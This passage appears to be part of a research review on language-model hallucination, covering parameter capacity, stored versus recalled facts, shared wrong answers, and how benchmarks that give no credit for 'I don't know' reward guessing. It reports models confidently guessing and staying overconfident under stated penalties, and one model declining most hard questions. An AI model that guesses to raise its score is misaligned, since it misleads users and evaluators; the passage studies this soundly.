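Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran the first version of Li's analysis in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and found serious problems. About 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and the code scored models differently from the paper's description. Correcting both cut the estimated size of GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. In a reply, Li said that AI agents had produced the paper and code in about four days, and agreed that the method could not reliably estimate the sizes of closed models. But Sturb and LawrenceC still found no improvement over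 time in any variation they tried, including comparisons within the same company and the same model family.

Li has since removed many of the ambiguous questions and simplified the scoring. Even so, the 90% prediction interval runs from about a third to about three times the estimated size. A model that scores like a typical 100-billion-parameter model could have from about 31 billion to 320 billion parameters.

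Refusals add to the uncertainty because Li's scoring treats a refusal as a missing fact, which makes a cautious model look smaller than it is. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the fifth-tier questions, compared with 15% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Sonnet 4's overall accuracy was 21.5 points lower. The newer model probably had not lost that much knowledge.

### Wrong answers that models share

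Li also took the questions in the fifth and sixth tiers that two models had both answered wrongly, and counted how often they gave the same wrong answer. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, which appear to share the same parameters, did so 56% of the time. For pairs of models from different companies, the median was zero.

The lack of overlap between unrelated models' errors fits better with each model inventing an answer when the fact is missing than with models copying falsehoods from their training text. Companies train on much of the same web text, so if most of these errors were copied from it, unrelated models would often repeat the same ones. Questions about years have many plausible answers, and 37 to 47% of responses to them were wrong, compared with less than 1% for questions about capitals.

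Some models from different companies did share errors. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 gave the same wrong answers as GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and two other models 36% to 50% of the time. Li thinks its developers may have trained it on text generated by several models. If so, it may have learned invented facts from that text along with real ones.

These comparisons often rest on a few dozen shared errors or fewer. Sturb and LawrenceC found that the scoring for questions about researchers favoured the way Claude models phrase their answers, which could distort comparisons between companies. The difference between sibling models and unrelated ones is large enough that it is probably real, but a score for a single pair is weak evidence of how a company trained its model.

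This gives an unrelated teacher an advantage in correcting a student, because it will usually disagree with a date the student invented, which at least shows that something is wrong.

### Errors on facts the model has seen

Li had no way to check whether each answer was in a model's training data. In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024), Hron, Culp and colleagues solved this problem by training models from scratch on a knowledge graph, a database in which every fact has a subject, a relation and an object. For example, the subject might be an album, the relation might be "has track" and the object might be a song title. The researchers gave a model a subject and a relation, and counted its answer as a hallucination if the training data did not contain that object for the pair.

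The models had between 3 million and 1.6 billion parameters. For a fixed set of facts, larger models trained for longer hallucinated less. But even with the smallest dataset, 1% of the full graph, the largest model gave wrong objects about 5% of the time on facts it had seen in training.

That dataset had about 6.5 million facts, so the largest model had nearly 250 parameters for each, which should have been ample at 2 bits per parameter. Some of its hallucinations came from randomness in how it picked words. When the researchers made it always choose the most likely word, the hallucination rate fell to about 1.5%. But many subjects had more than one correct object, such as a paper with several authors, and the model named fewer of them with this setting.

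Getting down to 5% took at least 20 passes through the data and a model about ten times larger than the size usually considered optimal for that amount of training. That optimum comes from the Chinchilla rule, which balances model size against the quantity of training text to get the best next-word prediction from a given amount of computation. Developers who follow the rule, or who choose even smaller models because they are cheaper to run, aren't aiming for perfect recall of the training data.

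The hallucination rate rose when the training data grew from 1% to 10% of the graph, with the model size and number of passes kept the same. More text usually improves a language model, but ordinary text repeats facts and has patterns the model can reuse. Each fact in the graph appeared only once per pass, so more data mostly meant more facts to memorise.

Every model hallucinated at least half the time on facts it had never seen. The models had not been trained to decline to answer, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a chatbot would guess. Extra passes through the data also eventually worsened performance on unseen facts, which limits how much a developer can make a model memorise without harming its other abilities.

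Hron and colleagues then trained detectors to spot the models' hallucinations. Each detector was a copy of one of the models, trained further to judge whether an answer was false. Larger detectors worked better, but larger models' hallucinations were harder to detect.

The researchers measured detection by plotting recall, the share of hallucinations that a detector catches, against precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. The area under this curve depends on how common hallucinations are, because precision does, though the researchers wrote that it doesn't. Suppose a detector catches 80% of false answers and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. If half of all answers are false, 94% of its alarms are correct. If only 5% are false, 46% are correct, even though the detector is just as good at judging each answer.

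The result shows that anyone checking a larger model's answers faces more false alarms for each remaining error, as would a teacher reviewing a fairly accurate student. It doesn't prove that the larger model's individual mistakes are more convincing.

### Why rare facts are lost first

When a model lacks space for every fact, the ones it drops follow a pattern, which *Predictable Confabulations* explains in terms of signal and noise. One can picture each stored fact as a direction in a space. A model stores far more facts than its space has independent directions, so the directions overlap, and reading out one fact also picks up a little of the others. The noise from each overlap falls roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of independent directions. The signal grows with the number of times the fact appears in training.

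A larger model has more directions and therefore less noise, which lets it recall facts with weaker signals. To test the idea, the researchers asked models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics. Some topics had millions of published works and others fewer than 50. They scored each reference on details such as its title, authors and year, and fitted the formula

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

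where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The constants α, β and γ come from the data. Size and topic together explained 60% of the variation across 16 models, and 74 to 94% within single families. In the middle of the curve, making a model ten times larger helped about as much as having several hundred times as many works on the topic. The researchers acknowledge that the formula fits their account without proving it, and other mechanisms could give the same curve.

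Li's results suggest that a model's recall of a fact depends on how often the training text states that fact, which can differ greatly from how famous its subject is. For the best-known institutions and places in his test, models got the name right 73% of the time and the founding year 47%. For the most obscure, the figures were 30% and 26%. People often mention a famous bridge but seldom say when it opened. Models did better than expected on the founding years of journals and worse on those of towns. A town's founding year may appear only in the history section of an encyclopedia article.

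Small models can also fail to learn rare material that they have room to represent. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on a mixture of 32 mathematical tasks, some common and some rare. They showed that a network with room for N features keeps the N with the highest utility, which is the frequency of a task multiplied by how much the feature helps with it. The network may therefore leave out a feature of a rare task and keep a minor detail of a common one, even with unlimited training data.

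They then withheld a rare task for a while, showed it to the networks in a single batch, and repeated the cycle. Small networks learned some of the task each time but forgot it as training on the common tasks resumed. Larger networks retained more of it between batches and gradually learned it. A larger network has already learned the common tasks well, so further training on them changes its parameters only slightly and erases less of what it has learned about the rare one.

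Huang and colleagues inserted new tasks into the ordinary training text of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters and saw the same pattern. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex.

These results concern tasks, and a single fact, such as a date, might behave differently. But Lu and colleagues also saw facts overwrite one another. A model trained only on company longitudes memorized 21% of them. After further training on book authors, it retained none of the longitudes. When they mixed two kinds of fact and showed one more often, the model memorized more of that kind and less of the other.

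### Why a 7-billion-parameter model still gets Wikipedia wrong

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, which *Physics of Language Models* estimates is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. Yet models of that size get many facts in Wikipedia wrong, which looks like a strong objection to the capacity argument.

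The estimate is loose because the researchers didn't measure how much knowledge the two sources contain. They put the sources at no more than about 20.5 billion words and said they believed these held fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or less than 0.7 bits per word. Even if the true figure were a few times higher, a 7-billion-parameter model would have room for a large part of Wikipedia.

A language model doesn't use its full capacity for useful facts, because most of its training text is something else. In one experiment, researchers filled seven eighths of the training text with biographies of people who appeared too rarely to be worth learning. Each useful fact still appeared 100 times, as in an earlier run without the junk, but the models stored up to 20 times less useful knowledge. Without the junk, models stored 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures to each fact. At that rate,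 a 7-billion-parameter model would hold 7 billion bits of useful facts, and a 20-fold loss would reduce that to 350 million.

Repeating the useful facts more often helped models trained on the mixture. After seeing each useful fact 1,000 times, they came within a factor of 1.3 of what models trained without junk stored after seeing each fact 100 times. Few facts outside the best-known articles are likely to appear 1,000 times in web text.

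Skills take up space as well. Lu and colleagues found that models memorised fewer facts when they also had to learn to classify product reviews or judge whether one sentence followed from another. People also ask about much more than Wikipedia covers. Lu and colleagues estimated that storing all of Wikidata would take a model about 140 times the size of one with 7 billion parameters.

So the objection is right that such a model could know much more than it does. Developers may be able to recover some of the lost capacity without making the model larger. *Physics of Language Models* reports that putting a special marker at the start of every useful passage, much as a web address might identify a page from Wikipedia, reduced the loss from junk text from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Some of the model's errors may also involve facts it has stored but doesn't produce when asked, and more capacity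 would not fix those.

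## Facts that are stored but not recalled

The third premise of the capacity argument is that wrong answers arise where a fact is missing. But a wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the model never stored the fact (an encoding failure) or stored it but didn't retrieve it (a recall failure). Researchers have tried to separate the two by asking for the same fact in several ways, repeating a question many times, and looking at the probabilities behind an answer. They disagree on what counts as storing a fact, which affects how much of the error they attribute to recall.

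### Testing storage and recall separately

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) built a test called WikiProfile from 2,150 facts in the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. One fact is that three former members of the group Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson.

To test whether a model has encoded this fact, the researchers give it the article's text up to the word "bassist" and have it continue. In a variant, they end the passage with a question about the bassist's name. If the model learned the fact from Wikipedia, it should reproduce the fact most easily in the original context.

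To find out whether the model knows the fact, they remove the passage and ask four questions. Two ask for the bassist, in different wordings. The other two are reversed and ask which band Paterson formed with members of Friends Again.

The model answers each question eight times. If c answers are correct and i are incorrect, the question's grade is

g = c / (c + i)

which leaves out partial answers and refusals. A model has encoded the fact if g is above 0.5 on at least one of the two passage tasks. It knows the fact if g is above 0.5 on all four questions. The researchers switch reasoning off for the passage tasks, so that the model can't work out the answer from other facts, but they ask the four questions both with and without reasoning.

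The study covered 13 models and more than four million answers. The table shows six of the models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were among the leading models in late 2025.

| Model | Not encoded | Encoded but not recalled | Recalled only with reasoning | Recalled directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 85% | 13% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57% | 29% | 4% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35% | 33% | 7% | 24% |
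| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 32% | 9% | 36% |
| GPT-5 | 4% | 12% | 22% | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2% | 11% | 15% | 72% |

In the Gemma family, encoding failures fall from 85% of facts at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, as expected from the capacity argument. Recall failures rise from 13% to about a third and then level off. Calderon and colleagues conclude that a larger model stores more facts but is not necessarily better at recalling them.

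The figures also support a more favourable reading if recall failures are counted as a share of the facts a model has encoded, since it can only fail to recall those. Even with reasoning, the 1B model failed to recall about 90% of its encoded facts, compared with 67% for the 4B model, 51% for the 12B model and 41% for the 27B model. By this measure, recall improved a great deal with size.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% and 98% of the facts, yet without reasoning they failed to recall 34% and 26% of them. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because a model counts as having encoded a fact after one success but as knowing it only after four. Without reasoning, GPT-5 knew about 65% of its encoded facts under the four-success rule, but would have known 83% if the researchers had required only the two ordinary questions and not the reversed ones. Someone who asks questions in the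 usual direction will therefore see fewer recall failures than the overall rates suggest.

### Rare subjects and reversed questions

Rare facts are harder to recall even when a model has stored them. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Without reasoning, it recalled 85% of the popular facts it had encoded but only 63% of the rare ones. For the strongest models, a wrong answer about an obscure person is therefore weak evidence that the fact is missing. Small models also encoded far fewer rare facts than popular ones, so they often lacked the rare fact altogether.

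Models struggle with reversed questions for a different reason. A model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B, a problem called the reversal curse. In WikiProfile, GPT-5 answered ordinary questions correctly for 83% of its encoded facts and reversed questions for 74%. But when the models could choose from four options, reversed questions were no harder than ordinary ones. This suggests that the models had stored a link that worked in both directions but struggled to produce the answer unaided. Multiple-choice questions are weaker evidence, however, because a model can sometimes rule out the wrong options without knowing the right one.

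The researchers compared questions close to Wikipedia's wording with more conversational ones in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference in overall success rates. A model could still start recalling some facts and stop recalling others when the wording changes. Even so, a reversed question looks like a stricter check than a reworded one on whether a correction has lasted.

### What reasoning recovers

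Reasoning models write out intermediate text before they answer. This helps them recall facts such as the name of a bassist, even though there is nothing to work out, as there is in a mathematics problem. By reasoning, these models recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most about 20% of the facts they had not encoded. The difference suggests that reasoning mainly helps a model reach facts it has already encoded.

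*Thinking to Recall* tested two explanations on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One is that the extra text simply gives the model more computation. To test this, the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On a set of difficult factual questions, accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with the filler. Longer filler helped up to about 2,000 tokens and then became less useful.

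The other explanation is that related facts act as cues. When the researchers asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name without reasoning and the right one after listing the kings in order. It also answered correctly with reasoning switched off when the researchers gave it the facts about the other kings from its earlier reasoning.

A model can also produce false cues. On the same difficult questions, 41% of answers were correct when every fact the model mentioned in its reasoning was true, compared with 26% when at least one was false. Harder questions probably lead to both more false cues and more wrong answers, but a gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

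The evidence conflicts on which models gain the most from thinking before they answer. *Thinking to Recall* found larger gains for weaker models, but the weakest model it compared, Qwen3-32B, was not very small. The paper also measured gains relative to each model's starting point and gave most weight to results over many attempts, up to 100. Much smaller models gained little on WikiProfile. Prompting Gemma 3 27B to think step by step recovered about 21% of the facts it had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with about 4% for the 1B model.

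Calderon and colleagues found that this prompting made Gemma models with 4 to 27 billion parameters more likely to answer correctly at least once in eight tries, but less likely to do so nearly every time. The reasoning seems to have made their answers more varied instead of improving recall. But unlike GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the Gemma models had no special training in reasoning, so their size may not explain this result.

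*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) compares three open models that do have such training. On TriviaQA, a trivia question set, reasoning raised accuracy from 45% to 60% for a model with 20 billion parameters and from 41% to 55% for one with 7 billion. For a model with 1.5 billion, accuracy rose only from 11.8% to 12.7%. The smallest model may be a poor example, though, because reasoning did not improve its mathematics score either.

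Ma and Hewitt then trained the 20-billion-parameter model by rewarding it for correct answers to trivia questions. Its accuracy rose from 60% to 70% on TriviaQA questions outside the training set, and from 31% to 35% on Natural Questions, a separate set taken from Google searches. The training gave the model no articles to learn from, so better access to stored facts probably explains much of the gain on Natural Questions. Practice at recall can't help much with facts the model has not stored, and on the much harder SimpleQA questions, accuracy rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, too small a change to rule out chance.

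### When a wrong word beats the right answer

*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) examined the probabilities a model assigns to possible first tokens of its answer. In one example, the correct answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave "Saint" a probability of 0.24, "St" 0.12, and "C", the start of another accepted name, 0.13. All the accepted openings together had a probability of 0.50, but the most likely single token was "Mos", the start of a wrong answer, at 0.31. The model always picked the most likely token, so it began the wrong answer.

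To find such cases, the researchers add up the probabilities of every token that could begin an accepted answer:

P_mass = Σ P(v | question), for all v in S

where S is the set of those opening tokens. They call a wrong answer a commitment failure if P_mass was at least 0.2.

Nine models answered 3,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. All nine had gone through instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. Commitment failures made up 16% of wrong answers for the smallest Qwen and Llama models, which have about a billion parameters. They made up 41% for the largest Qwen model (72 billion parameters) and 47% for the largest Llama model (70 billion). The number of commitment failures also rose, from 453 to 777 for Qwen and from 401 to 780 for Llama, even though the larger models gave fewer wrong answers overall.

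Split spellings explain only a small part of this rise. In about 80% of commitment failures, the model began with an accepted opening and went wrong later. Cases like Saint Basil's, where the first token was wrong, made up 3% to 10% of all wrong answers.

Even in those cases, the largest instruction-tuned models had usually put almost all of the correct answer's probability on one spelling, but the wrong token was more likely. Grouping the spellings together before choosing fixed only about 2% of these errors. Splitting the probability across spellings mattered more in small models and in base models, which have not had instruction tuning.

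Answers that start correctly and then go wrong are harder to interpret. If the correct answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine", the probability of "Adam" counts towards Adam Smith, although the model may have favoured Levine from the start. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate these two possibilities. They also marked an answer correct only if it contained an accepted name. If the only accepted answer were "New York City", a reply of "New York" would count as a hallucination and probably as a commitment failure. The 47% figure could therefore be well above the true share of errors in which the model had the answer.

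The researchers attribute the larger models' confident errors to instruction tuning. In cases where the first token was wrong, its average probability rose with size from 0.31 to 0.57 in the instruction-tuned Qwen models and from 0.33 to 0.49 in the Llama ones. In the base models, it stayed near 0.3. However, commitment failures also became more common with size in the base versions of Llama:

| Llama model | Commitment failures, instruction-tuned | Commitment failures, base |
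|---|---|---|
| 1B | 16% of wrong answers | 18% |
| 3B | 28% | 27% |
| 8B | 33% | 27% |
| 70B | 47% | 40% |

Instruction tuning therefore can't be the main reason these failures increase with size. It has a clearer effect on how strongly the model favours one answer. With a P_mass cutoff of 0.4 instead of 0.2, the share for the 70B model is 20% before instruction tuning and 37% after it.

### Small models that are sometimes right

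A model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026) studied this in *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, using ten base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote 100 questions about recurring events, such as who won a tennis tournament or an Oscar, and asked each about both 2020 and 2022. Each model answered every question 150 times. On the questions they kept, 81% of the answers were wrong.

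The models sometimes gave the right answer, so *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (ICML 2026) concludes that they had the knowledge but failed to retrieve it. Its abstract attributes the errors to "retrieval instability rather than knowledge gaps".

How they chose questions partly guaranteed that conclusion. For each model, they dropped any question with fewer than five correct or fewer than five wrong answers, which removed 22% of questions on average. The dropped questions included those the model almost never got right, where it was most likely to lack the fact.

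The threshold of five correct answers out of 150 is also low enough to reach by guessing. One question asks which country won rugby's Six Nations Championship. Only six teams take part, so a model guessing at random would be right about 25 times. Even with 20 equally likely candidates, it would have about an 87% chance of getting at least five right.

The researchers also found that correct answers to a question resembled one another more than wrong ones did, which let them sort a model's remaining answers fairly accurately after labelling only 30 to 50. The similarity doesn't show that the model had stored the fact, because correct answers usually name the same winner and wrong answers can name many different people, whether the model is recalling or guessing.

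### Lucky guesses that look like storage

Other researchers have proposed stricter rules for deciding what a model knows. *HACK* (2025) collects six answers to each question. It counts the model as knowing the answer if all six are correct and as not knowing it if none are, and it excludes questions with mixed results. *Inside-Out* (2025) counts a fact as known only if the model scores every correct answer above every plausible wrong one, however the question is worded. The score need not come from the answer the model writes, so this rule can detect knowledge that the model does not express.

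These rules can disagree about the same model. If it names the right winner in 10 of 150 attempts, Ricco and colleagues would count the fact as available. Six attempts would most likely contain no correct answer, so *HACK* would usually classify the fact as missing. The right answer would also fall below Yeom and colleagues' cutoff of 0.2, unless it shared its first token with other likely answers.

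The next table shows how each rule would treat a model that has no idea who won and picks evenly among six teams.

| Rule for having the fact | Result for the blind guess |
|---|---|
| At least 5 of 150 answers correct | Almost always passes |
| At least 0.2 of the probability on correct openings | Fails at 0.17, but a guess among five would pass |
| All 6 answers correct | Almost never passes, but lands in the middle group about two thirds of the time |
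| More than half of 8 answers correct on either of two tasks | Passes about 1% of the time |
| Correct answer scores above every wrong one | Fails, because all six teams tie |

Real guesses are rarely so even. A model that always answers "Ireland" would pass all of these tests for the years when Ireland won, so repeating a question can't rule out a lucky guess. *FAITH* (2026) gives such cases their own category, "Unknown but answered correctly", but placing an answer in it requires some other way to establish what the model knows.

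Calderon and colleagues guard against guessing better than most. They used a language model to filter out facts that looked easy to guess, and their four questions include reversed ones, which a model is unlikely to get right by giving an answer it favours. Fewer than 0.5% of facts passed all four questions without reasoning after failing both passage tasks.

The passage tasks are more open to guessing, because about 100 words of context can narrow the choices. The strongest models' encoding figures stayed high when the researchers raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99, so unstable guesses can't explain them, but a model that consistently guesses well from context could still pass. The test can also miss a fact that the model learned from another text and can't reproduce in the Wikipedia context. WikiProfile is still the best of these measures for comparing small and large models, but its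 split between encoding and recall is approximate.

### The mix of causes at each size

Of the facts that Gemma 3 1B failed to recall even with reasoning, it had encoded only about 13%. The share was 34% for the 4B model, 48% for the 12B, 58% for the 27B, about 75% for GPT-5 and 87% for Gemini 3 Pro. The premise that models give wrong answers because they lack the fact is therefore close to true for the smallest model and mostly false for the strongest ones, at least for facts in the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles.

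Better recall also helps explain why large models do better than small ones. With reasoning, Gemma 3 27B knew about 45% of the facts, and the 1B model knew about 1%. Either model would have known about 8% if it had recalled its own encoded facts at the other's rate. Most of the improvement came from the combination of more storage and better recall.

Poor recall may be partly a result of small size. *Predictable Confabulations* explains recall in terms of signal and noise. On that account, a fact in a crowded model can still be stored even when its signal is too weak for the model to recall it. A long passage from the original article might add enough signal for the model to recall the fact. If so, the distinction between missing and unreachable facts is less sharp than the names imply, and having too few parameters could contribute to both.

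Facts that a model never stored probably matter more on obscure subjects, even for large models. With reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 84% of the WikiProfile facts, but it answered only 39% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly. AA-Omniscience doesn't separate failures to store a fact from failures to recall it, and its questions differ from WikiProfile's in more than obscurity. Still, Li's results on rare facts suggest that GPT-5 never stored many of the answers.

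How to correct an error depends on its cause. When a 1-billion-parameter model gets a fact wrong, someone usually has to supply the fact, but a much larger model that gets a well-documented fact wrong may recall it if given only a related cue or more time to reason before answering.

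## Why a model guesses when it does not know

A missing or unreachable fact explains why a model can't give the right answer, but not why it gives a wrong one when it could decline. The fourth premise of the capacity argument is only an assumption that the model will answer anyway. To explain why models guess, Kalai and colleagues first prove the result mentioned earlier, that next-word training leads to false statements even if the training text contains none. They then argue that models keep guessing after later training because the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing.

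### Writing true statements and recognising them

The proof links writing a valid statement to judging whether a given statement is valid. It starts from a finite set of plausible texts, divided into valid texts V and errors E. The error rate, err, is the total probability the model assigns to texts in E. "I don't know" counts as valid, so err corresponds to the wrong-answer rate used here.

Half of the examples in the judging task come from the training text, which Kalai and colleagues assume is free of errors. The other half are errors picked at random from E. Any language model can act as the judge. It labels a text valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise labels it an error. If err_iiv is the share of examples it labels wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then

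err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of 2 arises because errors make up only half of the judging task. They are all equally likely, so each accounts for 1/(2|E|) of the task. If the model gives a false statement a probability above 1/|E|, it mislabels that statement, which adds 1/(2|E|) to its error rate in judging. It also writes the statement with that probability, which adds more than twice as much to its error rate in writing.

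The model can also mislabel true statements by giving them too little probability. A calibrated model still produces low-probability statements about as often as they occur in the training text. Few of the possible low-probability statements are true, so most of those it produces are false.

The subtracted ratio |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. For a birthday it is 2/364, or about half a percentage point, because one date and "I don't know" are valid and 364 dates are wrong. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model produces texts above the 1/|E| threshold and how often those texts occur in the training distribution.

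Suppose a model has never seen a certain person's birthday, and half of the replies to birthday questions in its training text give a date while the other half say "I don't know". A well-trained model will also say "I don't know" half the time and spread the rest of its probability evenly over 365 dates. When used to classify replies as valid or invalid, it accepts "I don't know" and rejects every date, so it mislabels only the true dates, which make up a quarter of the examples. The bound is then 2 × 0.25 − 0.005, or about 49.5%, and the model's actual error rate is 49.9%.

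Adding refusals to the training text doesn't solve the problem, because those refusals reflect what the writers didn't know. They give the model little information about which facts it has failed to learn.

### Facts that appear only once

A related bound estimates how many facts the training text lacks, using Alan Turing's idea that the share of items seen exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be new. If a fifth of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a model will probably not know the answer to about a fifth of further birthday questions drawn the same way.

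Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate, sr. For arbitrary facts, they prove that with at least 99% probability

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, such as 364 for birthdays. The term with N allows for luck in which facts the training text happens to include. With a million examples it is about 12 percentage points, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of only about 8% for a calibrated model. With a billion examples it is half a point, and the guarantee rises to about 19%. They also prove that some training method can produce a calibrated model with an error rate close to sr, so the bound can't be much higher.

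This bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters. It is the same for a small model and a large one trained on the same text, so it can't explain why the small one hallucinates more. Another result in the paper accounts for a model's limitations by replacing err_iiv with the lowest judging error that any setting of the model's parameters could achieve.

Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts each word from only the previous two. The prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so the model can't distinguish them. One should continue with "her mind" and the other with "his mind", so the model is wrong at least half the time. A model with too few parameters to store its facts would also have a high minimum error, though they don't calculate how that minimum changes with size.

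They suggest that poor models may also explain invented references. Models have often made up references, even though few real ones should appear only once in the training data, since researchers publicise their papers in many places.

### Why the bound does not make hallucination inevitable

The bound matters only if δ is small. Ordinary next-word training should keep it small, because if a model produced high-probability texts too often or too rarely, rescaling their probabilities would improve its predictions. Experiments mostly support this for base models. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that these models were well calibrated over the meanings of their answers, not just over single tokens. In OpenAI charts that Kalai and colleagues reprint, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterward.

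The singleton bound also assumes that the facts are random and unrelated, that each can be written in only one way, and that users' questions resemble those in the training text. Real training text breaks these assumptions and contains errors, which Kalai and colleagues expect to raise error rates further.

A model can avoid hallucination if δ is large. For example, a program could look up answers to a fixed list of questions, use a calculator for sums, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would decline far more often than its training text does. In the theorem, calibration depends on how the model's output compares with the training text, so this program would be badly calibrated even if its confidence in each answer matched how often it was right. Kalai and colleagues therefore describe hallucination as inevitable only for base models. Later training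 can teach a model to decline.

### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal. A guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore earns 0.01 points on average, while a refusal earns none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which a refusal may get 3 or 4 and a fair answer containing hallucinations may get 5 or 6.

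Their own run of SimpleQA shows how much a model's guessing can depend on the instructions. They asked two small OpenAI models the questions without mentioning scoring, then told the models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should guess if unsure.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
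| GPT-5 mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without instructions about scoring, the model that guesses more again scores higher on accuracy alone. When told to guess, GPT-5 mini answered another 62% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 6 points, so it had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong. The fourth premise therefore describes o4-mini well but GPT-5 mini badly, although both models lack most of the facts.

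The argument about incentives is harder to test than the theorem. Kalai and colleagues show that the tests reward guessing, but they don't measure how much those rewards influence developers. GPT-5 mini's behaviour suggests that a developer can train a model to decline to answer even while most public tests penalise doing so.

### Making wrong answers cost something

A test can discourage guessing by subtracting points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with a probability p of being right can expect

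p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is above zero exactly when p is above t.

If the threshold t is 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 version of the paper misprints it as 2.) An answer with a 90% chance of being right is then worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points on average. At 75% the expected score is zero, and at 60% it is −0.6, so the model should decline to answer. The net score on AA-Omniscience uses a penalty of 1, which puts the threshold at 50%. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), which uses the same rule in training, suggests a penalty of 100 for medical diagnosis, or a threshold of about 99%.

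Kalai and colleagues want existing tests to state the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that a model can adjust to it. They tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four declined to answer more often as the penalty rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. Stating the penalty helps only if a model can estimate its chance of being right, and these models were overconfident.

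### Partial knowledge makes it harder to decline

Kalai and colleagues argue that this estimate can be easier for a small model because a model that knows nothing about a subject, like the one in the earlier Māori example, doesn't have to judge each question separately.

Knowing something about a subject can also make a model too confident about the details. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared models' confidence ratings with the fame of the subject and with whether the model had answered the question correctly beforehand. GPT-4o's confidence correlated more strongly with fame (0.31) than with correctness (0.21). For Claude, the correlations were almost equal, at about 0.38 and 0.39.

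The Māori example shows only that a model can easily decline a whole category of questions about which it knows nothing. Most small models know a little about many subjects, so they also have the harder task of telling which questions they can answer. A model that answers 5% of questions correctly can decline all of them and be right to do so 95% of the time, but this doesn't show that it can tell which 5% it would have answered correctly.

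### Training a small model to judge its own answers

Developers can use penalties in training as well as in tests. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. *TruthRL* (2025) gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an expression of uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer. If a model sometimes declines a question and otherwise gets it wrong, scoring only for correctness gives all its attempts the same score. With the −1 penalty, declining scores higher than a wrong answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that developers can adjust the trade-off between accuracy and fewer hallucinations by changing the reward for declining.

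This method works poorly if the model never declines to answer, because training can't reward a reply the model never gives. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) mentions earlier work that ran into similar limits on open-ended tasks. One remedy is to first train the model on examples of refusals, which a stronger model can also supply.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a small model could learn to judge its own answers. They began with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Instruct and a set of mathematics problems. They first put a threshold t in each prompt and penalized wrong answers by t/(1 − t). This failed, as the model declined to answer about equally often whatever the threshold was, and too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty.

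They then had the model give every answer along with a confidence p between 0 and 1. A separate rule could withhold the answer if p was below the user's threshold. They averaged the reward over all thresholds, which gives

reward = 2p × v − p²

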